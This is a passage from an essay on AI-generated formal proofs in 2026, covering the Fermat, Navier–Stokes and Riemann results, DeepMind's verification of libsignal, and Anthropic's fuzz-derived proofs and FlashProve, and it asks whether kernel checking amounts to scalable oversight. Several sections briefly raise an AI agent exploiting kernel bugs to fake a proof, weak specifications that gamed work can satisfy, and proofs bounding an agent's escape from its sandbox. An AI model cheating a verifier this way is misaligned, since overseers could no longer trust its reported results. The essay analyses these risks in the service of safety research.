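Lean can check the reasoning in `parent` immediately, while another agent works on `child`. If `child` were false, Lean would still accept `parent`, but nobody could prove `child`, and the theorem at the top of the graph would stay open. A false card therefore wastes time but doesn't make the final theorem less reliable.

The agents' reviews saved only some of that time. On the last day, one agent reported that a lemma it had approved that morning was false. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the first agent had only argued about. Two days earlier, agents had found a false statement in one branch of the proof, corrected it and finished the branch in under three hours.

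The last card closed at 10 p.m. on 17 August. People had written the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The finished proof used 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many as Mathlib has. The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. Anthropic used a general-purpose internal model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, not a dedicated prover.

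The platform had checked each card against only the statements directly beneath it, so it could have missed a circular argument. If an agent had proved `child` using a theorem that itself depended on `parent`, every card would have passed even though the circular argument proved nothing. One agent told colleagues that night that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Claude chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published, so this message is only weak evidence of how careful the agents were in general.

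The next morning the team recompiled every card outside the platform, and the day after that it built the whole tree as one Lean project. The build would fail if any `sorry` remained or if the theorem relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The tool comparator then confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement in a separate file and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The independent kernel nanoda also accepted the proof.

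Anthropic claimed in its announcement that proof assistants demonstrate correctness "beyond a doubt", which is too strong given the kernel bugs that became known that summer and autumn. The risk was relatively low for this proof, though, because it follows an argument that mathematicians have understood for three decades and none of the known bugs was likely to be triggered by accident.

In a written assessment two weeks later, Claude acknowledged that the proof was unreadable, that its theorems covered only the special cases the argument needed, and that more than 300 files redeclared the same basic lemma. Moving to a newer version of Lean changed 26 per cent of the proof files. Mathlib would not accept the files as they stand, and its rules for AI-written contributions also require contributors to understand everything they submit. Buzzard nevertheless said that such proofs were now "robust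 enough to be built upon". He is right about their logic, but maintaining them would take a lot of work.

### Navier–Stokes: a paper and a different proof

OpenAI's next result concerned the open question of whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million each. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026, announced that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest if a suitable smooth force acts on it.

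OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used its Codex tool to pass useful ideas between the groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the answer 88 hours after the start. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The internal model found the argument, and GPT-6 Astra formalized it.

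Mathematicians generally believed the result, but they couldn't learn much from it. The manuscript was 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement criticising the AI companies' approach to their field. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group on reviewing and sharing results, but said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

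OpenAI's theorem also answers only one version of the official question, in which an external force acts on the fluid, as the Clay Institute's wording allows. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which summarises reporting by Scientific American, says that mathematicians care more about whether flows stay smooth without an external force, and that this question remains open. As in the sorting example, the written requirement left out what people mainly wanted, but here the experts knew the difference from the start.

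On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the paper. The team also proved in its preprint, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026), that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into formal language. Written mathematics is often ambiguous, and a faithful translation has to resolve each ambiguity as the writer intended. In the standard ranking of unsolvable problems, this translation problem is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. The theorem concerns the worst possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. The preprint's examples of real mistranslations are better evidence of that.

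Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the mismatch took two weeks of detailed checking to find and that OpenAI has confirmed it. The company says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem therefore probably stands. But the kernel checked only the Lean version, so mathematicians who study the 166 pages to learn how the singularity forms are reading an argument that has not been machine-checked. OpenAI released the two together without noticing, or at least without mentioning, that they differed.

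OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results on 6 October, after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems. These are OpenAI's own counts, as relayed by The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI promised to add more. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. With so little computing needed per result, a lab can produce more mathematics in weeks than specialists can review in years. For a little-known problem, few experts may ever check that the Lean statement expresses it correctly.

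Later that month OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another prize problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. It did not release the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and, as Hindustan Times reports, would first "like to be convinced that it is correct". Outsiders cannot check the proof, by reading it or by running a kernel on it, until it is public.

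### The Riemann Hypothesis: one statement, 17 million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all the others have real part ½, and its truth would determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, consisting of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

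Fermat's Last Theorem had a human proof before Claude formalized it, and the Navier–Stokes result came with a paper, but the only complete version of the Riemann Hypothesis proof was the Lean code. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the method, which treated what the theorem states separately from whether the proof is valid.

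The statement is short enough to read. In Mathlib, it is essentially this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

Every complex zero `s` of the zeta function, other than the easy cases −2, −4 and so on, has real part ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must return something everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes that point so that the choice of value can't affect the statement.

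*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make Claude's task easier. A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta` that the statement uses. There is good reason to, because Loeffler and Stoll's project also used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers, a nineteenth-century result, and a badly mistaken definition would probably have caused problems in that proof.

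The community then had to confirm that Alpöge had proved this statement, not a similar-looking one. It put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a feature of the checker con-leche, compared that file with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and both found an exact match.

To check the proof itself, dozens of people compiled the code and produced the same raw export, a plain list of definitions and proof terms. The export is safer to check than the source code because it is only data, while Lean source code can run programs as it compiles, which a malicious file could use to interfere with the check. Lean's official kernel accepted the export, and so did several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

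Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own record of the checks. All 175,187 modules compiled and replayed through the kernel, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The theorems include a generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function.

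Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof. These formal proofs assume that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound, and any such proof for a checker this powerful would need a similar assumption. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, created con-leche after the run of kernel bugs. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that some people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug than to write a hard proof. He considered the worry theoretical because he had never seen an agent try this without being told to.

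The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved after the certification. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of its methods, but by December no journal had published a complete account for human readers.

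### Whether a kernel's verdict is oversight

The Riemann certification met the literal definition of scalable oversight better than any experiment in the safety literature. Within a day, people who could neither have found the proof nor followed it established that it was almost certainly correct. They had to understand only the few lines stating the theorem, and machines checked the other 17 million. OpenAI's prover-verifier games had used grade-school problems with known answers, while the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years.

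The arrangement is also simpler than debate. In the terms of Irving and colleagues, the proof is the candidate answer *x*, and the kernel is the fast judge that verifies it. No opponent has to point out flaws, because the kernel can check every step itself. This holds even if the prover is dishonest, provided that the kernel is sound and the statement is right. Checking has also remained practical so far, with a clean build of the Fermat proof taking about six hours on 96 processor cores.

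One objection is that the Riemann Hypothesis was an exceptionally favourable case. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the question meant, and specialists had written the formal version before the proof appeared. Most things that people want from an AI system, like the hiring decisions in Irving's example, have no agreed formal statement. Even within mathematics, the October manuscripts cover hundreds of problems that few people know well enough to confirm that they are worded correctly.

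The other objection seems to me more serious for AI safety. A kernel checks a claim, but safety researchers mostly want to supervise the system that made it. In the Navier–Stokes episode, OpenAI monitored its agents during the run, and a sound check showed that the Lean theorem was true. The company still had an incomplete picture of what its models had produced. It published a paper and a formal proof that contained different arguments, and outsiders had to discover this. Such a mistake is embarrassing in mathematics, but if an agent is editing software or running a laboratory, the unnoticed difference could cause harm.

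Formal proof is therefore a form of scalable oversight that already works in practice, but only when all the judge needs to know is whether a precisely stated theorem holds.

Neither Anthropic's Fermat announcement nor OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement mentions scalable oversight. Anthropic wrote that it hoped formalization would reduce referees' work and preserve trust in mathematics, and added that a formal proof should not replace one that people can understand. OpenAI wrote that its goal in releasing its result was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". It also wrote about wanting steerable, accountable AI systems and about pacing its research deliberately, but it did not present the Lean proof as a means to either.

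### The four markers

The teams were small groups of researchers and mathematicians, and neither lab described them as safety teams. The proofs were in pure mathematics, though in 2026 Anthropic also applied Claude to proofs about software, which could much more reasonably be called safety research. Both labs measured success by the theorems proved, the open problems solved and the days or hours the work took.

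Reporting on capabilities is the stated aim closest to a safety purpose, since outsiders can't prepare for progress they don't know about. But the same announcements also promoted the models. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how both companies had turned difficult mathematics into an unusual form of marketing, and Alpöge's proof appeared in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut. Anthropic also gave a reason that is plainly about capability research. Claude seems to prove new results more easily when it can write parts of them in Lean, which it uses to test its hypotheses as it works.

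All four markers therefore point to capability research, as they did for AlphaProof. In the systems that OpenAI and Meta built from 2020 to 2022, the kernel graded practice attempts during training, but in 2026 it also let the public check whether to believe a result from an untrusted author, which is the use that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind.

The labs supplied the proofs, but people outside them did much of the work that made them trustworthy. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the language, provided comparator. Volunteers wrote alternative kernels, and number theorists wrote the definitions in Mathlib. Breitner's con-leche is the part of this episode most directly connected to AI safety, because he built it partly in response to the worry that an AI system might cheat. He built it while on leave, with no particular assignment.

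## AlphaProof Code and the verification of Signal's encryption library

On 10 November 2026, ten days before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Google DeepMind announced a set of Lean proofs about software in everyday use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging apps Signal, WhatsApp, Google Messages and Facebook Messenger. The system, also called AlphaProof Code, is a team of AI agents that write specifications and proofs. The agents that wrote the proofs ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, whereas AlphaProof had used a small network that learned by attempting millions of formal statements. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean in a four-week project.

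### The security properties

Signal's handshake, called PQXDH, lets two people agree on a secret key even when one of them is offline. A second mechanism, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps changing the keys as they talk. In simplified form, each step turns the current key kᵢ into a key mᵢ for one message and a new current key:

(mᵢ, kᵢ₊₁) = F(kᵢ)

F is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A thief who copies k₅ from a phone can compute m₅, m₆ and so on, but not m₄. Earlier messages therefore stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. To protect later messages, the two phones regularly exchange fresh secrets and mix them into the key. A thief who has lost access to the phone doesn't know the new secret, so can't compute later keys. This is post-compromise security, and it fails if the thief still has access.

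Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties, along with authentication and the secrecy of the handshake, using two standard kinds of proof. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as unbreakable and show that an attacker who intercepts and recombines messages can't obtain the secret. Computational proofs treat the attacker as an algorithm with limited computing power and bound its chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

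### Proving things about machine code

A compiler translates libsignal's Rust code into processor instructions. DeepMind's proofs are about the compiled instructions, in this case for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design in most phones, so nobody has to trust the compiler. This matters because compilers can undo security measures. For example, forward secrecy depends on the phone wiping its old keys, but compilers often delete instructions that overwrite memory the program never reads again. A proof about the source code could confirm that a key is wiped while the compiled program leaves it in place.

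A proof about machine code needs a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. Here is one for a toy processor with a single eight-bit register:

```lean
inductive Instr where
  | double   -- add the register to itself
  | clear    -- set the register to zero

def step (x : Nat) : Instr → Nat
  | .double => (x + x) % 256
  | .clear  => 0

def run (x : Nat) (code : List Instr) : Nat := code.foldl step x

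theorem quadruples (x : Nat) (h : x < 64) :
    run x [.double, .double] = 4 * x := by
  simp only [run, List.foldl, step]
  omega
```

The function `step` gives the effect of one instruction, and `run` executes a list of them. The theorem is that two doublings multiply the register by four if it starts below 64. The condition is necessary because eight bits can't hold 256, so a register that starts at 64 ends at 0. A proof that used unlimited whole numbers for the register would not account for this overflow.

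DeepMind's researchers did the same for a real processor. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the stages:

1. The researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for agents that would draft specifications, prove theorems or coordinate the others.
2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the Arm instructions, registers, memory and system calls, and of how a Linux process behaves.
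3. People and a mix of AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines to check the protocol's mathematical reasoning, and another 5.3 million to connect it to the individual instructions in the binary. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for people to examine.

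The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the work in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). A commenter asked who would read it all, given that a paperback has about 10,000 lines. The proofs would fill about 650 paperbacks, but the kernel checks them. People have to trust only the specifications and the model of the processor, which total about 26,000 lines, or fewer than three paperbacks.

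Those three paperbacks are still far more to check than the few lines that state the Riemann Hypothesis. If the model gives one instruction the wrong effect, the theorems don't describe the real processor. The definitions that DeepMind's agents wrote for this project have also had few other users who could notice mistakes, unlike Mathlib's zeta function.

### Deciding what to prove

Chaudhuri and colleagues said they spent most of their effort on specifications. "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," they wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware. They also found that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature" on the protocol.

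It is easy to get the handshake's specification wrong. The "PQ" in PQXDH stands for post-quantum, because the handshake should resist future quantum computers. But according to Libnanews' *Signal*, its published description claims this resistance only for secrecy. Authentication still rests on an assumption that a quantum computer could break. If a specification required post-quantum security for the entire handshake, it would be false, and no agent could prove it. Leaving out authentication would make the proof easier, but a handshake that accepted an impostor could then satisfy the specification.

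To test their specifications, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure in both cases. These proofs are better evidence that the specifications catch the bugs than failed attempts to prove the code secure would be, because agents also fail to prove true statements. If the specifications had been as weak as the one that `lazySort` satisfied, the buggy versions might have passed. Two known bugs are a small test, though, and the researchers could have had them in mind when they chose what to specify. They found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

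Independent evidence also suggests that specifications are the weak part. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks, each with a human-written specification in Lean. Three general coding agents found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, which tended to be too loose, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The best agent wrote a program and proved it correct for 92.3 per cent of the sound specifications.

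The same audit suggests that having people write the specifications may not be the best remedy. The best agent's own specifications were arguably valid for 98.8 per cent of the tasks, although that figure rests mainly on the agents' judgment, which the researchers then inspected. For small functions, an AI draft with human review may be safer than a specification that a person writes alone. It is much harder to say whether this holds for Signal, where a reviewer has to notice that a type of attack is missing.

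### What the proofs leave out

The result covers one build of libsignal for Arm processors running Linux, with a little extra code around it. ETV Bharat's article on the announcement says the proofs reach "the exact code running on devices", which is too broad because an iPhone runs a different build.

According to Libnanews, the proofs assume that low-level cryptographic components behave as described in statements called contracts. A mistake in the arithmetic inside such a component could therefore break the encryption without contradicting any theorem. Chaudhuri and colleagues also do not list resistance to side-channel attacks, such as inferring a key from how long a calculation takes, among the properties they established.

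The proofs do not cover the rest of the app. Tom's Hardware points out that they would probably not catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages. Even if the encryption worked perfectly, the conversation could still leak through the screen, the keyboard or the phone's operating system.

The claims about speed and novelty also need some care. Tom's Hardware compares the four weeks with twenty years of work on the seL4 operating-system kernel and six on the CompCert compiler, but Google has not disclosed what its project cost. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises Ars Technica, the researchers said that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of the code had sped up their work. Academics had also worked on machine code before, and Nasrabadi (2025) built CryptoBap, which verifies protocol implementations directly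 on Arm and RISC-V instructions. DeepMind's narrower claim is to be the first to verify the unmodified code of a widely used protocol.

### Signal Shot and the source code

Another project, Signal Shot, had set out to verify the same library months earlier. It is a joint effort of Signal, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Beneficial AI Foundation, Max Tegmark's AI safety organisation. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, spoke at its pre-launch on 1 April 2026, and his slides, *Why Lean?* (2026), describe the plan.

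Signal Shot starts from the Rust source code, which a tool called Aeneas translates into Lean. People write the specifications, and coding agents can write the proofs. People then check that the proofs are readable and easy to maintain. It would be hard for the 6.5 million lines from DeepMind's agents to meet that standard.

Slides that Tegmark and the foundation presented in Paris on 20 April, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026), include a function from a library for the elliptic curve Curve25519. The library works with remainders after division by p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers are too big for one 64-bit register, so it splits each into five parts:

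a = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄

The function adjusts the five parts that represent a number. Its specification requires the output to equal the input modulo p and each part to stay below a limit. Without the limit, a later calculation could overflow, as the toy register did. Proofs about the protocol usually assume that this low-level arithmetic is correct, so Signal Shot could prove some of what AlphaProof Code assumes. Somebody would still have to connect theorems about the Rust source with theorems about Arm instructions.

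Verifying source code has a practical advantage over verifying a binary when the code keeps changing. The company Cryspen had worked with Signal's engineers on the core of a new post-quantum component, and Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run automatically and flag any change that breaks an expected property. A proof about a binary is tied to particular instructions, which can change with every release or new version of the compiler. DeepMind's agents may be able to repair their proofs easily each time, but four weeks of work on one version isn't enough to tell.

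However, source-level tools handle some kinds of code better than others. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which switches off some of the compiler's protections, and Lean attributes about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software to it. Runtime Verification, a company that uses Aeneas, wrote in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that its experience is with safe code and that parts of Signal's software rely heavily on unsafe code. The company also had to rewrite one function in another project before verifying it. DeepMind's method doesn't need to distinguish safe from unsafe code, because both are just instructions in the compiled program.

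In April, Signal Shot was still asking volunteers in its slides to fill in specifications and proofs for basic functions. The project planned to verify the protocols and the individual functions separately, then connect the two, and then address how sessions and protocols fit together. Less than seven months later, DeepMind announced proofs that connected the protocol to the code.

The projects have several links. Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri, who announced DeepMind's result, sit with de Moura on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science that Signal Shot uses. The foundation's slides list Samuel Schlesinger of Google as a collaborator, and he is apparently the Sam Schlesinger of Google who co-wrote the AlphaProof Code paper. However, all nine of the paper's authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and these links don't establish that DeepMind used Signal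 Shot's specifications.

### The four markers, applied to a security proof

Chaudhuri, Kohli and Anton Kovsharov had all worked on AlphaProof Nexus. On the Signal work, they joined three other DeepMind researchers and three people from elsewhere in Google. DeepMind published the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), under "Research". The makeup of the team suggests that this was capability research, as it did for AlphaProof.

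The stated aim was secure software. In the abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues write that AI could make formal verification practical for real systems, and the announcement describes future uses in medical devices, power grids and defence against fast, large-scale cyber attacks. The abstract doesn't mention AI safety. DeepMind did the work at no cost to Signal, and it is unclear whether the company plans a commercial product, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. The stated aim shaped the design, since a lab that wanted only a harder test for its prover would not have needed to model a Linux process.

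The Signal work resembles safety research in its subject and mostly in its measure of success. The proofs are about deployed software that protects people's conversations, and DeepMind reported which protections hold and whether the system recognised real flaws, whereas it had reported AlphaProof's results in Olympiad points. But the emphasis on four weeks and millions of lines also advertises Gemini.

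The work is also much closer than AlphaProof to the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues. The processor model and the assumptions about attackers are the world model, the security properties are the specification, and the agents' proofs and Lean's kernel are the verifier. But the guarantee covers an encryption library, so the safety claim it supports is about what an attacker can achieve. Within the model, the theorem holds for every attacker, including a hostile AI system. It doesn't stop such a system from taking over the phone or persuading the user to hand over the messages.

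A similar proof about the software that confines an AI agent to its test environment could support the stronger claim that the agent cannot get out by certain routes. The proof would still not establish anything about what the agent would try to do.

DeepMind's researchers and a foundation concerned with AI safety chose the same library and proof language, and wanted similar theorems. AlphaProof Code's subject and results would suit a safety project, and only its team and stated aim place it outside safety research.

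## Anthropic's proofs about open-source software and model inference

Anthropic turned to proofs about software shortly before Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code. In October 2026, it reported that it had worked with Theorem, a software verification company, to prove roughly that the code in 123 open-source libraries doesn't crash. This property is much simpler than the several that DeepMind proved about one encryption library. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company prove which AI model wrote a reply.

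### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Developers often look for crashes by fuzzing. A program called a fuzzer generates millions of inputs, passes them to the code under test and records any that make it fail. To fuzz a library, somebody first writes an entry point, a short function that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to one part of the library, such as an image decoder. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can't try every input. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs of just eight bytes, and a fuzzer that tried a million per second would need about 585,000 years to get through them.

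An entry point is already most of a specification, because the person who wrote it expects the library to survive any input. In outline, the theorem for an entry point E is:

for every input d of at most N bytes, running E on d never causes a crash

According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, which summarises a report by Interesting Engineering, Claude converted existing fuzz tests into specifications and then proved that 239 entry points don't crash under certain conditions. The project used Rocq, but a toy version in Lean shows how the method can expose a bug:

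```lean
inductive Outcome where
  | ok
  | crash

-- read byte i of a file that has `size` bytes
def readByte (size i : Nat) : Outcome :=
  if i < size then .ok else .crash

-- the parser should skip positions past the end of the file
def parse (size i : Nat) : Outcome :=
  if i ≤ size then readByte size i else .ok

theorem parse_safe (size i : Nat) : parse size i ≠ Outcome.crash := by
  unfold parse readByte
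  split <;> simp_all
```

Lean rejects this proof because the remaining goal is `i < size`, but the parser has checked only that `i ≤ size`. In a ten-byte file, whose bytes are numbered 0 to 9, the parser also tries to read byte 10. Changing `≤` to `<` in `parse` removes the bug, and Lean then accepts the same proof. A fuzzer that picked `i` at random from all 32-bit numbers would hit the one bad value about once in four billion tries, although good fuzzers favour such boundary cases.

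Claude's proofs were far harder because they were about compiled machine code for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. They total about 180 million lines, and a typical proof is about 600,000. By comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the whole CompCert compiler at 42,000 lines of Rocq. The length of Claude's proofs isn't a merit, since a human expert would look for general lemmas and reuse them to keep the proofs shorter.

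As with AlphaProof Code, people still have to trust the specifications. The fuzz tests existed before the project, so nobody wrote them to suit the prover. But Claude converted the tests as well as proving the theorems, so each theorem is reliable only if the conversion is accurate. The theorems also depend on what the specification counts as a crash. A real processor may read a few bytes too far and carry on, so fuzzers usually run code with extra checks that stop it when this happens. A specification needs an equivalent rule.

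The property is also weak, because a decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, just as `lazySort` always returned a list in order.

### What the proofs found, and where they hold

Anthropic said the project had uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs. In one library, a counter could underflow during decompression. In unsigned 64-bit arithmetic, subtracting 4 from 3 gives about 18 quintillion, so a program that uses such a counter to decide how much more it may write can write far outside its own memory. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely get that far, because they rely on running many small inputs quickly. РБК-Украина also describes a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and an out-of-range read that depended on the order of file operations.

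Claude also fixed bugs and proved the updated code safe for every input the specification covers, whereas a fuzzer can show only that the old input no longer causes a crash.

Proof also suits a problem that Anthropic has helped to create, the backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities in open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had used Claude to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of only 629 that the maintainers had patched. Reporting more bugs doesn't help volunteers who are already behind, and they can't tell from a list of bugs whether any others remain, whereas a proof can establish that the code satisfies one particular property.

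Anthropic acknowledged that the guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each theorem, and only single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs running in a model of Linux. A single-threaded program does one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover bugs caused by two parts of a program using the same memory at once. A statically linked program contains all the library code it needs instead of loading some of it when it starts.

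Most phones and personal computers don't use RISC-V processors. Their users still benefit when a mistake in a library's source code is fixed, because such a mistake usually affects every processor. But a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't carry over to the Arm version.

### Deciding what code should do

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how AI models find and exploit weaknesses in software, had already worked on testing, the step before proof. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a library's code and documentation, infers properties that should always hold, and uses a testing tool to search for inputs that violate them. For example, it found that a NumPy function that should return only positive numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

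Inferring the property was often the weak point. Maaz and colleagues examined 50 of the agent's 984 reports and judged 56 per cent to be valid bugs. The agent reported that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function supports more than one calendar system. A prover given the agent's property would have correctly shown that the function violated it, but someone would still have had to ask the maintainers whether the function was meant to satisfy it. The researchers' example of a property test checks only that a sorting function returns its output in order, so `lazySort` would pass.

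Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment that measured how much it helps to supply the right property. The test used 21 known logic bugs, where software breaks a rule it should follow without necessarily crashing. One method asked Claude Mythos 5 to prove the code correct in ordinary prose, with no proof assistant, and look for places where the argument failed. It found 8 bugs when Claude had to work out the rules from the source code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. Newer models could recall many of the older bugs from their training data, which may have raised both scores. Even so, the gap suggests that specifications from fuzz tests are attractive mainly because somebody has already written them, and that "doesn't crash" leaves out most of what users need from a library.

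### Proving which model wrote a reply

Customers can't see inference, the process of running a trained AI model to produce a reply. A company that resells access to several models could secretly substitute a cheaper one, or an intruder could alter the text before it reaches the user. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a step towards solving this problem. Its eight authors include the Frontier Red Team's collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

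FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof, not a formal one. It is a file that a cheater could produce only by breaking the underlying cryptography or by extraordinary luck. The process has these steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. The commitment doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider can't later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to.
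2. A customer sends a prompt, and the provider returns a reply.
3. The provider runs a program called the prover, which uses the weights, the prompt and the reply to make the proof.
4. The customer, or anyone else, runs a verifier on the commitment, prompt, reply and proof. The verifier never sees the weights.

If *C* is the commitment, *x* the prompt and *y* the reply, the provider is proving that it knows weights *W* such that

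Commit(W) = C and Model(W, x) = y

Checking this can be much cheaper than running the model. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and there is a quick random test for a claimed product. Suppose a provider claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 51]

where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies them by the second matrix to get 17 and 23. Multiplying those by the first matrix gives 63 and 143. Multiplying 1 and 2 directly by the claimed answer gives 63 and 145, so the claim is false. With matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication by the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications and this check about 50 million. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, a wrong answer has at most a one-in-that-prime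 chance of passing.

Interactive proofs, which resemble OpenAI's debate scheme, rely on random questions like these. In a system like FlashProve, the verifier can't see the matrices or question the prover. Instead, the prover typically derives the random questions from its own earlier messages, using a function whose results it can't predict or control. The result is a zkSNARK, a short proof that reveals nothing secret and needs only one message.

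Such systems favour whole numbers because the random test depends on exact algebra. Ordinary AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results and so breaks that algebra.

### What Anthropic proved in Lean

The FlashProve team used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol. Two of them, completeness and soundness, were also goals of OpenAI's prover-verifier games. They mean that the verifier accepts honest proofs and, except with negligible probability, rejects false claims. The third, zero knowledge, means that the proof doesn't reveal the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes two verifiers. The Lean verifier is slow, but the team proved that it accepts only the statements that the soundness theorem covers. The faster C++ verifier is for everyday use and has no such guarantee. The two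 agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence, but some unusual, malicious input could still fool only the C++ verifier.

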